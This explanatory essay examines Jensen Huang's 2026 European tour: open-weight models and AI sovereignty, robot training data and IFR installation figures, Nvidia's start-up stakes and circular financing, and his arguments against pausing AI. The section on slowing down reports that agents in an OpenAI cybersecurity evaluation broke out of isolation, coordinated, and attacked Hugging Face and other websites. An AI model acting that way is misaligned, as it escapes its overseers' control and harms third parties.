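Moonshot's release supports Huang's claim about the gap more strongly than Mistral's does. It cut the distance between the best closed model and the best downloadable one from 26 points to 12. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reports that Kimi took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model. A European firm willing to use a Chinese model can therefore stay within a few months of some closed American models, if it has the hardware. Kimi has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is nearly three times what Large 4 would need at the same compression.

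Whether using open models counts as Europe narrowing the gap depends on what Huang meant. They give European users better AI, but they don't make European developers better at building it. American firms can download the same weights, so Europe gains no advantage over them. Moonshot can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, but it could keep the next one closed.

The gap may not matter much to the hospital firm. A third of the index tests research-level science and very hard exam questions, and a model can be poor at both and still write a good discharge letter. The gap matters more to a company that wants an agent to work on difficult software for hours.

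### Joe Tsai's version and Nvidia's package

Six days before Huang spoke in Paris, Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, made much the same case in Turin. He told founders and investors that open source was "the only way to go" if Europe wanted AI sovereignty (Constantin, 2026, *Joe Tsai*). Tsai also gave a reason that is absent from Huang's reported remarks in Paris. He said a country that relies on another's technology can lose it when the other's government changes, so Europe should train and run models on its own computing infrastructure (IT之家, 2026, *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：开源是欧洲发展AI的最佳选择*). He thought Europe's best training material was the data its factories hold.

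Alibaba also has a commercial interest here. Two weeks earlier, it had announced new cloud regions in Finland and the Netherlands (Euronews, *Alibaba to open new cloud regions in Finland, Netherlands and Turkey*, 2026). Tsai's warning about foreign governments applies as much to Chinese cloud companies and American chips as it does to American cloud companies and models.

Dina observed in The Next Web that neither Huang nor Tsai is European and that "both sell the inputs". Dina objected that users of open weights would still be paying Nvidia for hardware. Open models may even increase that spending. An online service shares its GPUs among thousands of customers and can keep them busy day and night, while the hospital firm's four GPUs would be mostly idle outside working hours. If many institutions run their own models, the world needs more GPUs for the same amount of work. Some customers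 would also be leaving services that use other chips, such as Google's Gemini, which runs largely on chips Google designed. Basu describes Huang's strategy as a bet that governments and institutions will want their own data centres running open models.

This helps explain why Nvidia gives models away. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) describes a range of them that Nvidia announced in Berlin on 21 October. The Nemotron models handle text and images, and Nvidia publishes datasets and training recipes alongside them, so users can learn more about how it made them than they could from the weights alone. Kumo uses business records to predict things such as whether a payment is fraudulent. Other models are for robots, self-driving vehicles, protein design and quantum computers. Mistral, in which Nvidia holds a stake, contributes to Nemotron,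 as do two other European developers, Black Forest Labs and H Company.

At the Berlin event, Nvidia also offered these models together with its chips as a "full-stack" package for sovereign AI, Basu reports. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that, alongside the ready-made computing centre described earlier, Nvidia presented a design for controlling AI agents that combines its processors, networking chips and security software. A government that bought all of this would own the machines and could change the models as it liked, but one American company would supply nearly every layer in the table except the building and the electricity.

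Six weeks later, in Washington, NVIDIA said its latest open models would "advance U.S. technology leadership". Such models can serve both American leadership and European sovereignty, since anyone can download them. But if they help both sides equally, they can't do much to change Europe's position relative to the United States.

### The reply on Huang's side

Huang's defenders can answer that this sets the standard for sovereignty too high. No country makes every layer of AI itself, and American developers buy Nvidia's chips too. The test should be how quickly a supplier could do harm. An online service can cut a customer off in an afternoon, but a GPU the customer already owns keeps working, and so does a model stored on the customer's own disks. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) makes Nvidia's own case for local machines, which is that companies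 can run open models on them and retrain the models with their own data. If Nvidia stopped selling to Europe, the hospital firm would have the rest of its machines' working life, perhaps several years, to find another supplier. It could move its weights to another maker's chips, although it would need new chip software.

That is a good answer for the hospital firm, whose needs change slowly, but a weaker one for Mistral, which has to keep improving its models to stay in the race Huang described. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs and Large 4 on 4,000 newer ones, and its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, expects further gains as the company adds training capacity. If GPU deliveries stopped, Large 4 would still run, but Mistral would have to train its successor on the GPUs it already had.

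## Why Huang pointed Europe to robots and factories

Mistral has to keep buying GPUs because it competes on language models, where American companies have far more compute. At Davos in January 2026, on stage with Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, Huang argued that Europe could compete on better terms in robotics. Invezz quotes him as saying that Europe had "missed the last US-led software era" but still had an "incredibly strong industrial manufacturing base". Robots need good machinery as well as good AI, so a region that builds machinery would have a chance it didn't have in software.

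Huang stressed robotics again in Paris on 13 October, but gave more of his reasoning in Berlin on 21 October. He said there that no region was as committed as Europe to building "mechatronics, electronics and mechanical systems" with precision and care, according to KSL. Mechatronics combines a machine's mechanical parts, electronics and control software into one working system. trend.at's *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA, adds that Huang called the skills and data Europe had gained from such work an excellent basis for physical AI, above all for humanoid robots.

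Few people would dispute that Europe has the skills. It is harder to judge whether Europe has useful data, which depends on how developers train a robot.

### How developers train a robot model

Most factory robots repeat a fixed path set by an engineer, so every part has to arrive in the same place. Suppose a German pump maker wants a robot to press rubber seals into pump housings. Seals bend, and no two lie in the tray the same way, so a fixed path won't work. The firm needs a model that uses camera images and the robot's joint positions to produce new motor commands many times a second.

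A language model's developer can start from trillions of words that people have already written. No comparable collection of arm movements exists, so someone has to produce them.

One way to collect training data is for a worker to steer the robot arm by remote control, fitting seals while a computer records the images and movements. The model then learns to predict the worker's next movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. But an hour of work yields at most an hour of data. Skilled workers also rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. A robot that drifts a few millimetres off course can end up in a position unlike any in the recordings, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

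Simulation is much cheaper per hour. A program calculates how the arm, seal and housing would move, the model tries to fit the seal, and training makes the movements that worked more likely. A data centre can run thousands of copies at once, and 4,000 copies running in real time give the model 11 years of practice in a day. But rubber sliding over oily metal is hard to simulate, and 11 years of practice with the wrong friction may be useless on a real pump. Developers therefore vary the friction, weight and lighting at random, hoping that the real workshop falls within the range.

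Data from working machines can narrow that range. If the pump maker has spent ten years recording the force used to press in each seal and which pumps later leaked, developers can correct the simulation and concentrate on the cases that go wrong. Such records aren't available online, and a start-up in California can't produce them without running a pump factory. Huang's argument is strongest here, because European manufacturers could supply this scarce data.

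These records have limits as training data, though. Firms kept them to control quality, so they may have force readings but no matching video. Formats will differ between firms, and many firms regard the contents as trade secrets. One pump maker's logs would help with little besides seals. The advantage would go to companies that can pool data from many factories, which Europe's many small and medium-sized manufacturers can't do alone.

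Nvidia supplies most of the rest. Its GPUs train the model, its Omniverse and Isaac software runs the simulation, and its Jetson computers run the finished model inside the robot. Nvidia gives away some of the simulation software, as it does its Nemotron models, but the software requires Nvidia's GPUs. KSL notes that Nvidia's early lead in processors and software for robots gives it a commercial interest in European industry succeeding. However, Nvidia would earn just as much from robots built in the United States.

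One of the products Huang presented in Berlin could reduce demand for the mechatronics skills he praised. Nvidia plans to offer a preconfigured system for humanoid robots, so that developers don't have to tune the mechanics, sensors and software to one another before they start training, trend.at reports. Mechatronics engineers do that kind of tuning. Nvidia developed the first such robot, the 1.4-metre Agile One SN, with the German company Agile Robots, mainly for research laboratories. If the system succeeds, Agile Robots will gain, but firms that sell this tuning may lose customers.

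### What the robot counts show

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body whose members include robot makers, counts the industrial robots that factories install each year. The figures below come mainly from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The EU total is an estimate from IFR's *Germany Installed 41 Percent of the EU's Industrial Robots* (2026), which gives 24,842 installations for Germany.

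| Where | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| EU | about 60,600 | −11% | 10% |
| Germany alone | 24,842 | −8% | 4% |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |

In Paris, Huang spoke of narrowing the gap with the United States. In factory robots, the EU is ahead of the United States, having installed over 50% more, but it is far behind China. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) breaks the Chinese total down by industry. Electronics makers installed 96,400 robots, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Each of these industries installed more robots than all EU factories combined, and Europe considers itself strong in the last two.

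The EU has just over 700,000 industrial robots at work, or 14% of the world's 5 million, according to IFR's *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units* (2026). But its share of new robots is only 10%, so its share of the total is shrinking. China passed 2 million working robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), and in 2025 it added half as many as the EU has in total.

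Europe compares best on robot density, the number of robots per worker. Germany has 469 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, behind only South Korea and Singapore, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). China had 166 in 2024, which IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* ranks 22nd in the world. This supports Huang's claim about skill, because a German engineer is much more likely than a Chinese one to work in a plant with many robots. It gives less support to his claim about data, because the amount of data depends on how many machines are running, not how many people work beside them.

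These figures describe who uses robots, whereas Huang's remark about mechatronics was about who makes machines. A robot built in Bavaria and sold to Shenzhen counts toward China's total. The IFR's clearest figures on makers are for China, where domestic brands sold 195,000 robots in 2025. Those sales, which exclude exports, were 55% of the Chinese market and 32% of all robots installed worldwide. Foreign brands, including European and Japanese ones, sold the other 159,000, and their sales grew by 27%, faster than those of Chinese brands. So European robot makers can do well while European factories buy fewer robots, but they would be doing so in China, where many of the machines producing new data would also be.

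China's government also wants to apply AI to robots, as Huang urges Europe to do. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a driver of growth, and its robotics strategy emphasises technological self-reliance, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029, which would bring it to between 430,000 and 520,000 robots a year, or 53 to 64% of the 806,000 that the IFR forecasts worldwide. The IFR represents companies that sell robots, so its forecasts may be too high, but it has no obvious reason to favour China over Europe.

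SIDO Lyon, a French technology trade fair, argues on its blog that China's large home market also lets its robot makers test a new robot on a vast number of nearby customers, fix what breaks and move quickly to mass production. If that is right, China's advantage in data will help it improve its hardware, and European precision will matter less each year.

### Mercedes-Benz, and what is running so far

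In January, Invezz wrote that proof of Huang's case was "already rolling off factory floors". Its examples were robotics initiatives and partnerships at Mercedes-Benz, Siemens, Volvo and the parts maker Schaeffler. The most ambitious was a plan by Siemens and Nvidia for the "world's first fully AI-driven adaptive manufacturing site". The plan is evidence that Siemens takes the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that such a site would work.

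Mercedes-Benz is the more useful example because its work with Nvidia is at several stages. It already sells cars with Nvidia chips in the driver-assistance system, which can steer and brake but leaves the driver responsible. Full self-driving is still in development. Ola Källenius, its chief executive, said in Berlin that the technology could bring deaths from human error "down to zero" once "we have full autonomy", ABC News reports. Mercedes, Volkswagen and Volvo will also use Hyperion, Nvidia's preconfigured set of hardware and software for self-driving vehicles, in future, according to trend.at.

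So the part on sale is a driver's aid, and the part that would count as physical AI in Huang's sense is mostly a plan. Cars still suit his argument better than pumps do, because a large carmaker has many identical machines on the road. If customers agree, each car can record its camera footage and what the driver did next. This is the remote-control method described above, except that the drivers are unpaid.

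Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Agile Robots told Reuters that it would start production in late 2026 and make 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027. For comparison, 2,000 is about 3% of the number of industrial robots installed in the EU in 2025.

Huang's own demonstration in Berlin showed how much work remains. He shared the stage with Microducks, duck-shaped robots 25 centimetres tall from the French start-up Pollen Robotics. They could do somersaults, but when he told four of them to take a nap, only three lay down at once, and another faced the wrong way as he finished his speech. Liang saw limits in motion control, in understanding instructions and in stability. A toy-sized robot on a stage isn't a fair test of industrial robotics, but factories do need reliable robots. A robot that fits a seal every 30 seconds with a 99% success rate will fail about once every 50 minutes.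 Fixed programs may do better than that, which is one reason factories still use them.

### Who would pay, and who would own the result

A company that wants to make robots by the thousand has to build a production line before it has much to sell. The humanoid maker 1X, founded in Norway, took orders for its home robot in October 2025 at $20,000 each, according to SVRC, a robotics research site. If Agile Robots charged the same, 2,000 robots would bring in $40 million, which is unlikely to pay for a large factory. Investors have to cover the difference. Start-ups need the largest sums at the late stage, when they have a working prototype and need hundreds of millions to produce it in quantity. Europe has fewer investors who can provide that much than the United States does. Nvidia's stakes in Genesis AI, Agile Robots and Neura Robotics help, but most of the companies that need such money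 will have to find other investors.

Many European robotics firms have foreign owners. The Chinese appliance maker Midea bought Kuka, Germany's best-known robot maker, in 2017. The American company Teradyne owns Universal Robots of Denmark, and in October 2025 the Swiss-Swedish group ABB agreed to sell its robotics division to SoftBank of Japan. SVRC describes 1X as "US capital on European hardware". Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, bought Pollen Robotics, the company behind the ducks, in 2025.

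The Polish technology site Spider's Web took this worry furthest in its article on the Berlin speech, *Nvidia zamieni Europę w robotyczną kolonię. Prezes odleciał* (2026). It predicted in the headline that Nvidia would turn Europe into a "robot colony", and it dismissed as utopian Huang's promise that every company in Europe would become an AI company. "Colony" is too strong for what has happened so far. Kuka still builds robots in Augsburg, and foreign owners have often brought money that Europeans didn't offer. But an owner can decide where to send the data its robots collect and where to train the next model on it. European companies could then build excellent machines and supply the data from their factories, but still buy the finished model from abroad. Europe would then be consuming the AI, which Huang told his Berlin audience to avoid.

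## What Nvidia's investments buy, for Europe and for Nvidia

Nvidia is also becoming a foreign part-owner of European technology by buying stakes in companies. In Berlin on 21 October 2026, Huang said Nvidia had announced stakes in 14 start-ups in the previous week.

### The companies

Huang announced four French deals in Paris on 13 October. 金融界's *力推开源AI！黄仁勋欧洲行敲定20亿美元投资* (2026) describes what those companies do. The next day he announced five British deals in London, as Basu reports. Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) lists them, and Butcher's *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia* (2026) examines each one. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* is the source for details of Prima Mente's work. For Genesis AI, Pigment and Entalpic, the last column is an inference from the company's business.

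| Company | What it does | Link to Nvidia's products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctolib (France) | Medical booking and software for doctors | Will use Nvidia's chips and open software for its health assistants |
| Genesis AI (France) | AI models, simulation and hardware for general-purpose robots | Probably trains and simulates on GPUs |
| Pigment (France) | Business planning software that forecasts results and tests scenarios | Probably needs GPUs to run its AI features |
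| Entalpic (France) | AI for designing materials, especially surfaces used in chip-making | Probably trains on GPUs, and could help chip-makers |
| Boltz (Britain, according to Nvidia) | Open-source AI models for drug discovery | Trains models, which takes GPUs |
| Foresight (Britain) | Software that helps builders finish data centres sooner | Lets Nvidia's customers install GPUs sooner |
| Hiverge (Britain) | Software that searches for better algorithms | Can make AI training faster |
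| Prima Mente (Britain) | AI models of the biology of Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and ALS | Trains on Nvidia GPUs and processes genetic data with Nvidia software |
| Riverlane (Britain) | Error correction for quantum computers | Has shown that GPUs can speed up recalibration of its decoder, which works out what errors have occurred |

Boltz may not be a European company. Nvidia called it London-based, but Butcher found that every funding database lists it in Boston.

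Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) reported the German deals on 20 October. trend.at names four German companies as examples of Nvidia's holdings: the robot makers Agile Robots and Neura Robotics, the AI developer Black Forest Labs and the satellite maker Reflex Aerospace. Some of these may be older investments rather than part of the deals Tech.eu reported.

Huang helped launch the shared supercomputer Sferical One in Sweden, but Basu's country-by-country account of the tour mentions no Swedish stake. The French, British and German deals add up to 13, so one of Huang's 14 remains unidentified.

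### What can be traced of the $2 billion

The companies in the nine French and British deals are named, but the amounts invested are undisclosed. Huang gave none in Paris, and Butcher (2026) notes in *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups* that Nvidia disclosed none in London, although "astronomical amounts" were circulating that day. Outsiders therefore can't trace any of the $2 billion to these nine companies and have only Huang's word for the total.

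Earlier funding suggests that most of the $2 billion did not go to four of the 14 start-ups. Before October, Riverlane had raised $125 million, Foresight about $30 million in announced rounds, Boltz $28 million and Hiverge $5 million. If Nvidia had matched all of that, it would have spent less than $200 million, leaving an average of about $180 million for each of the other ten. Doctolib is big enough to take an investment of that size, but it would be a lot for most start-ups. Either a few of the French or German deals were very large or the $2 billion covers more than the 14 start-ups.

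The second explanation is plausible because, according to McHugh, Huang's wider total covers investments in European "startups and partners", and partners could include established companies. Nvidia may also not have paid the money yet, since Butcher describes the British investments as planned.

In Berlin on 21 October, Huang said Nvidia had invested "nearly" $10 billion in the past year, according to trend.at. That is almost certainly the rounded sum of the $8 billion and $2 billion from his Paris speech, and so includes no additional investment.

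In his speech, Huang put Nvidia's investments at $10 billion for the year and 14 start-ups for the week. According to the summary above trend.at's article, Nvidia put the $10 billion into those 14 start-ups, which would be over $700 million each. Nvidia also took part in 14 European funding rounds in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The matching number is a coincidence, because those rounds took place over a whole calendar year, before the tour.

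Huang may have already promised some of the money he announced in London. In September 2025 NVIDIA (2025) pledged £2 billion, about $2.7 billion at the time, to British AI start-ups, alongside venture capital firms such as Accel and Balderton. Butcher says the October stakes build on that pledge, so adding the £2 billion to the $10 billion would probably count some of the money twice.

### How large the sums are

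Dina reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, 15 times what Huang promised in Paris. Nvidia committed more than $40 billion to AI companies in the first four months of the year. In September it was reportedly considering investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic's IPO, about as much as it had invested in all of Europe in a year.

By July 2026 Nvidia's equity holdings had reached $99 billion, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Some of that increase may reflect higher share prices rather than new investment. Dina notes that the holdings are in companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

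The sums are much bigger by European standards. Mistral's latest funding round raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) at a valuation above €21 billion, and no European technology company has ever raised more. European technology companies raised €7.8 billion in February 2026 and €7.5 billion in March, according to Tech.eu. At that pace they would raise about €90 billion a year, and Nvidia's $10 billion would be about a tenth of that. Huang's joke in Paris about being the biggest venture capitalist in Europe may be close to the truth.

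Doctolib shows why the price of a stake matters as well as its size. Investors valued the company at €5.8 billion in 2022. In April 2026, shareholders sold about €300 million of existing shares at a valuation of €3.6 billion, 38% lower. An investment of €100 million would have bought 1.7% of Doctolib at the 2022 valuation and 2.8% at the April 2026 one.

The fall doesn't prove that Doctolib's business got worse. Investors paid high prices for technology companies before the 2022 downturn, and shareholders who want cash often accept a discount. But Nvidia may have bought into one of France's best-known start-ups at a low price, which would be a good deal for Nvidia and a worse one for the existing owners whose stakes it diluted. Doctolib got no money from the April sale, because the buyers paid the selling shareholders. Hürriyet Daily News describes Nvidia's investment as new funding, so this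 time the company probably does get cash.

### How an investment can come back as chip orders

In circular financing, a supplier invests in companies that then spend money on the supplier's products. In an invented example, Nvidia invests $100 million in a start-up that trains robot models. The start-up uses some of the money to rent GPUs from a cloud provider, and the provider uses some of the rent to buy more GPUs from Nvidia. The rest pays for wages, electricity, buildings and interest. The percentages in the table are made up.

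| | Start-up that spends mostly on staff | Start-up that spends mostly on compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia invests | $100 million | $100 million |
| Start-up spends on renting GPUs | $30 million (30%) | $80 million (80%) |
| Cloud provider spends on Nvidia GPUs | $15 million (50% of the rent) | $60 million (75% of the rent) |
| Share of the investment that returns as sales | 15% | 60% |

Nvidia also keeps its stake in the start-up. If its GPUs cost a quarter of their selling price to make, the $60 million of orders earns Nvidia $45 million before other costs. The stake has then effectively cost it $55 million, while any other investor would have paid the full $100 million. With the first start-up, the effective cost is $89 million. This discount is real only if the orders depended on Nvidia's investment. If another investor would have put in the same $100 million, Nvidia would have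 made those sales anyway.

Nvidia can get back more than its original $100 million in sales if the cloud provider borrows. Suppose the second start-up signs a contract to rent GPUs for five years at $80 million a year. The provider borrows from a bank against the $400 million contract and immediately orders $250 million of GPUs. Nvidia's sales rise by $250 million, although the start-up has money for only the first year's rent, and that money came from Nvidia. If the start-up fails in the second year, the provider may be unable to repay the bank unless it finds another customer for the GPUs.

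Suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Carmakers lend money to people who buy their cars, and the demand is still real because most buyers have wages and repay the loan. The same is true of AI if the customer has its own income and the supplier's money only brings a purchase forward. But if the customer can't pay for chips any other way, its orders overstate the demand for AI, and they will stop when the supplier stops investing.

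An equity stake is also riskier for the supplier than a loan, because the start-up never has to repay it. If the start-up fails, Nvidia loses both a customer and its investment.

By this standard, some of Nvidia's European business looks healthy. AstraZeneca, Ericsson and the other owners of the Swedish supercomputer earn their money from products such as drugs and telecoms equipment, and would earn it without Nvidia. Doctolib sells software to doctors. A robotics start-up that has yet to sell a product is closer to the example in the table. Even if 60% of the $2 billion came back to Nvidia as orders, it would amount to $1.2 billion, compared with $18 billion for the same share of the OpenAI investment. Circular financing is therefore mainly a worry about Nvidia's American investments, though a collapse there would affect Europe too.

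### Fears of a bubble

In October 2026 investors were worried about the kind of borrowing in the example. Shares and bonds of CoreWeave and other neoclouds (the GPU rental firms) had plunged, Basu reports, and investors feared that these companies would struggle to repay their debts. They also questioned how much of the demand for Nvidia's chips would continue without Nvidia's money. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, which is also a customer, and named it in an older post about the companies it backs.

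Huang's answer is that demand is still growing. In September he predicted that Nvidia would sell twice as many chips in 2027 as in 2026, and that the world would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to 金融界. Huang knows Nvidia's order book better than any outsider, so the first prediction deserves some weight. But orders from indebted neoclouds count the same in that book as orders from companies with plenty of cash, so the forecasts don't show whether the buyers will be able to pay.

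If the fears prove right, Nvidia's sales and the value of its stakes would fall together, because it has invested in many of its customers. It would probably have less money for European start-ups, and those that had counted on a second investment from Nvidia would suffer most. Other companies might benefit, because the GPUs of bankrupt neoclouds would still work and somebody would rent them out, perhaps at lower prices.

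### Butcher's case that the gifts serve Nvidia

Mike Butcher, who writes for the start-up news site Pathfounders, thinks the British deals all fit Nvidia's wider strategy and are much less generous than they look. Riverlane could help put GPUs inside quantum computers. Hiverge works on faster AI training, and Boltz and Prima Mente train biological models. Foresight helps build the data centres that Nvidia sells to.

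He adds that the United States is keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Nvidia has to find growth elsewhere. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported by 金融界. That is 44% fewer than a year earlier, a drop of more than half a million chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs, so replacing the lost sales would take over a hundred customers of its size, if the chips were comparable. Start-ups alone can't buy that many. Their main value to Nvidia may be that they build products on its chips and give governments and large companies a reason to buy more.

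Butcher also claims that Nvidia is choosing companies the British government has already chosen. Prima Mente and Ineffable Intelligence, which was already in Nvidia's portfolio, were both in the first group of companies backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. Riverlane also fits this pattern, since the UK's National Security Strategic Investment Fund was already an investor. Butcher thinks the government benefits by getting outside approval of its choices, and Nvidia benefits by getting its technology into companies that taxpayers are helping to grow.

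The overlap may have an innocent explanation. Britain has a limited number of promising AI start-ups, so two investors looking for the best ones would often pick the same companies without trying to please each other. The government's backing also makes a start-up less likely to run out of money, which any investor would like.

Butcher is most persuasive about the computing time that Huang promised British researchers. It is for research into the safety and security of AI agents at University College London, Oxford and Imperial College London, and Nvidia valued it at $250 million over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) points out that Britain has no major AI developer but wants a leading role in evaluating AI. Butcher expects the gift to earn Nvidia goodwill with a government that runs the AI Security Institute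 and could influence the global debate on AI safety.

Nvidia is giving U.K. AI safety researchers $250 million in computing rather than cash. British cloud companies will provide the computing, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). If Nvidia pays those companies for it, some of the money may return to Nvidia when they buy more GPUs, so the gift could cost Nvidia less than $250 million.

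It is still a large gift for university researchers. At the earlier estimate of a little over $5 billion a year to equip and power a gigawatt, $50 million a year would pay for nearly 10 megawatts, about as much as Mistral used to train Large 4. Few academic groups have comparable computing power. *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reports the concern that the gift could make Britain more reliant on American technology, but many of the experiments might not happen without the gift.

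### What the start-ups get

Nvidia is open about investing strategically. In the older post, it wrote that its venture fund supports "innovators who are deeply relevant to NVIDIA" and aims for strong financial returns. A deal that helps Nvidia doesn't necessarily harm the start-up, because a supplier that profits when its customers grow has a reason to help them.

Journal du Net's *Nvidia entre au capital de Doctolib pour soutenir l'IA souveraine en santé* (2026) reports that Nvidia bought a stake in Doctolib to support sovereign AI in health care, and Doctolib's head, Stanislas Niox-Château, describes the goal similarly. Niox-Château has a reason to speak well of a new shareholder, but also has a business to run and presumably could have refused the money.

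Besides money, Nvidia's backing gives start-ups credibility with customers and a closer relationship with its engineers and partners, according to Le Fil IA's summary of FrenchWeb's article. Credibility matters to a firm like Hiverge, which had raised only $5 million and has to persuade much larger companies to trust its algorithms. That relationship with Nvidia could also help a start-up get GPUs when they are scarce.

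Nvidia reports that its Blackwell GPUs let Prima Mente train models nearly three times as fast. But Prima Mente can use those GPUs without Nvidia owning part of it, so the faster training isn't a benefit of the investment. The company is building its next model, which combines five kinds of biological data, with time on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. Its co-founder Hannah Madan hopes to use AI to find subtypes of Alzheimer's, which research suggests could number 25. Finding them would be valuable to patients whoever owned the company.

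Start-ups can also get some of the other benefits without selling shares. According to GENCI's *AI Factory France × NVIDIA Program Launches at VivaTech* (2026), Nvidia's start-up programme, Inception, gives its members access to French and European public supercomputers with Nvidia GPUs. Access is free for companies that do open research and have their research and development in Europe. A young company that mainly needs compute could start there and sell shares to Nvidia later, perhaps at a higher price. The public bodies that fund those supercomputers would pay much of the cost, and Nvidia would gain another company that builds on its chips.

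## Huang's case against slowing down and against early regulation

In Paris on 13 October 2026, Huang rejected calls to slow AI down and said that developers could make it safely, according to a paraphrase in Hürriyet Daily News. He explained his reasons more fully in Berlin the following week.

At a press conference in Paris on 22 October, the day after his keynote, Huang criticised "doomers", people convinced that AI will escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. AFP's *Dangers de l'IA* (2026) quotes him, in French, as saying that talk of the end of human civilisation "is not true". He thought such scenarios spread because they make headlines, and he called for "responsible optimism". But he also said that anyone who knows they are causing harm has to stop immediately.

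Huang made a factual claim, that people overstate the danger of AI, and a strategic one, that Europe loses by waiting. Someone could reject the first and still accept the second, because they see no point in Europe slowing down alone even if AI is very dangerous. It is also possible to think AI is fairly safe and prefer that Europe wait while American companies make the expensive mistakes.

### Who wanted to slow down

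Reports of the Paris speech don't name the people Huang was answering. One European group that fits is PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023. It campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful models until developers can show they are safe. In October 2025 Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports doing so. Greenpeace objects mainly to the spread of data centres. Hürriyet Daily News says European governments had sought a role in developing international safeguards, which is a milder aim than a halt or a ban.

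Events that summer helped the campaigners. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. AFP reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also intruded on dozens of websites.

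The best case for slowing down is that developers have already lost control of some agents, are making new ones more capable, and have no method that reliably keeps agents within limits. A slower pace would give researchers time to find one. This argument doesn't depend on predicting the end of civilisation. Huang's rule about stopping works for a faulty car, which the maker can recall after the first accidents, but not for harm that nobody can undo. In late September Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned that people with bad intentions could now use AI to create viruses that kill hundreds of millions, and a developer who stopped after learning of such a virus would be too late.

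Huang's statement that the end of civilisation "is not true" is a weak reply to this. It addresses people who are certain of disaster, but someone who puts the chance at one in fifty can reasonably consider that risk far too high. A frightening story could also be right even if it spreads because it makes headlines.

Huang made a better argument on 19 October, in a public conversation in Berlin with Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. 观察者网's *“世界科先声”编译* (2026) gives a Chinese translation. Huang said an industry without safe products has no future, and that companies have to invent the technology that makes products safe. His example was the self-driving system Nvidia is developing with Mercedes-Benz. On this view, engineers learn to control AI by building it, so a halt would also stop the work on safety. The Hugging Face break-in offers some support, since it happened during a test and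 researchers learned from it. This is a reason to keep building and testing models, but it doesn't settle how fast companies should make them more powerful or sell them.

### What Europe would gain or lose by waiting

Huang's strategic claim is stronger. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute. If it switched off every GPU tomorrow, it would give up its own AI industry and delay the world's by about three weeks. The other 95% would have to grow by about a twentieth to replace the loss, and Epoch AI measured growth of 2.6-fold a year.

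That is a good argument against Europe stopping alone, but PauseAI wants an international halt, and the argument doesn't apply to an agreement that includes the United States and China. It is hard to know whether such an agreement is possible, and Huang doesn't address the question in his reported remarks.

The arithmetic also has little bearing on rules for selling AI in Europe. The EU can require an American company to test a model before offering it to European customers, wherever the company's GPUs are. This gives the EU more influence than you would expect from 5% of the world's compute, although a company could respond by leaving Europe out of a launch.

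Waiting would also harm some European firms more than others. A hospital that starts using an AI assistant a year late misses a year of time savings, but probably gets a better assistant. If Mistral waited, it would lose staff and customers to American rivals and might not get them back. In the Berlin conversation, Huang told German manufacturers, "You don't have another chance" (McHugh, 2026, *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI*). He may be right about companies that want to lead in robot models, but he is probably wrong about a pump maker that only wants to buy a robot.

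### The exchange with Merz

The conversation took place at an investment summit to which Merz had invited around 200 business leaders, according to *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026). Merz asked Huang for advice and said that politicians in Brussels were arguing intensely about AI rules, that no rules and overly strict rules were both wrong, and that AI had already done some harm.

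Huang answered that technology companies must first develop ways to make AI safe, and other companies must then adopt good practices for using it, according to 孔尔军's *黄仁勋直接对德国总理说* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Industry standards and government rules would build on both. He wanted those rules to cover particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology, much as governments regulate products that use the internet. He had taken the same position a month earlier at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, according to Stanciuc's *Regulate the products* (2026).

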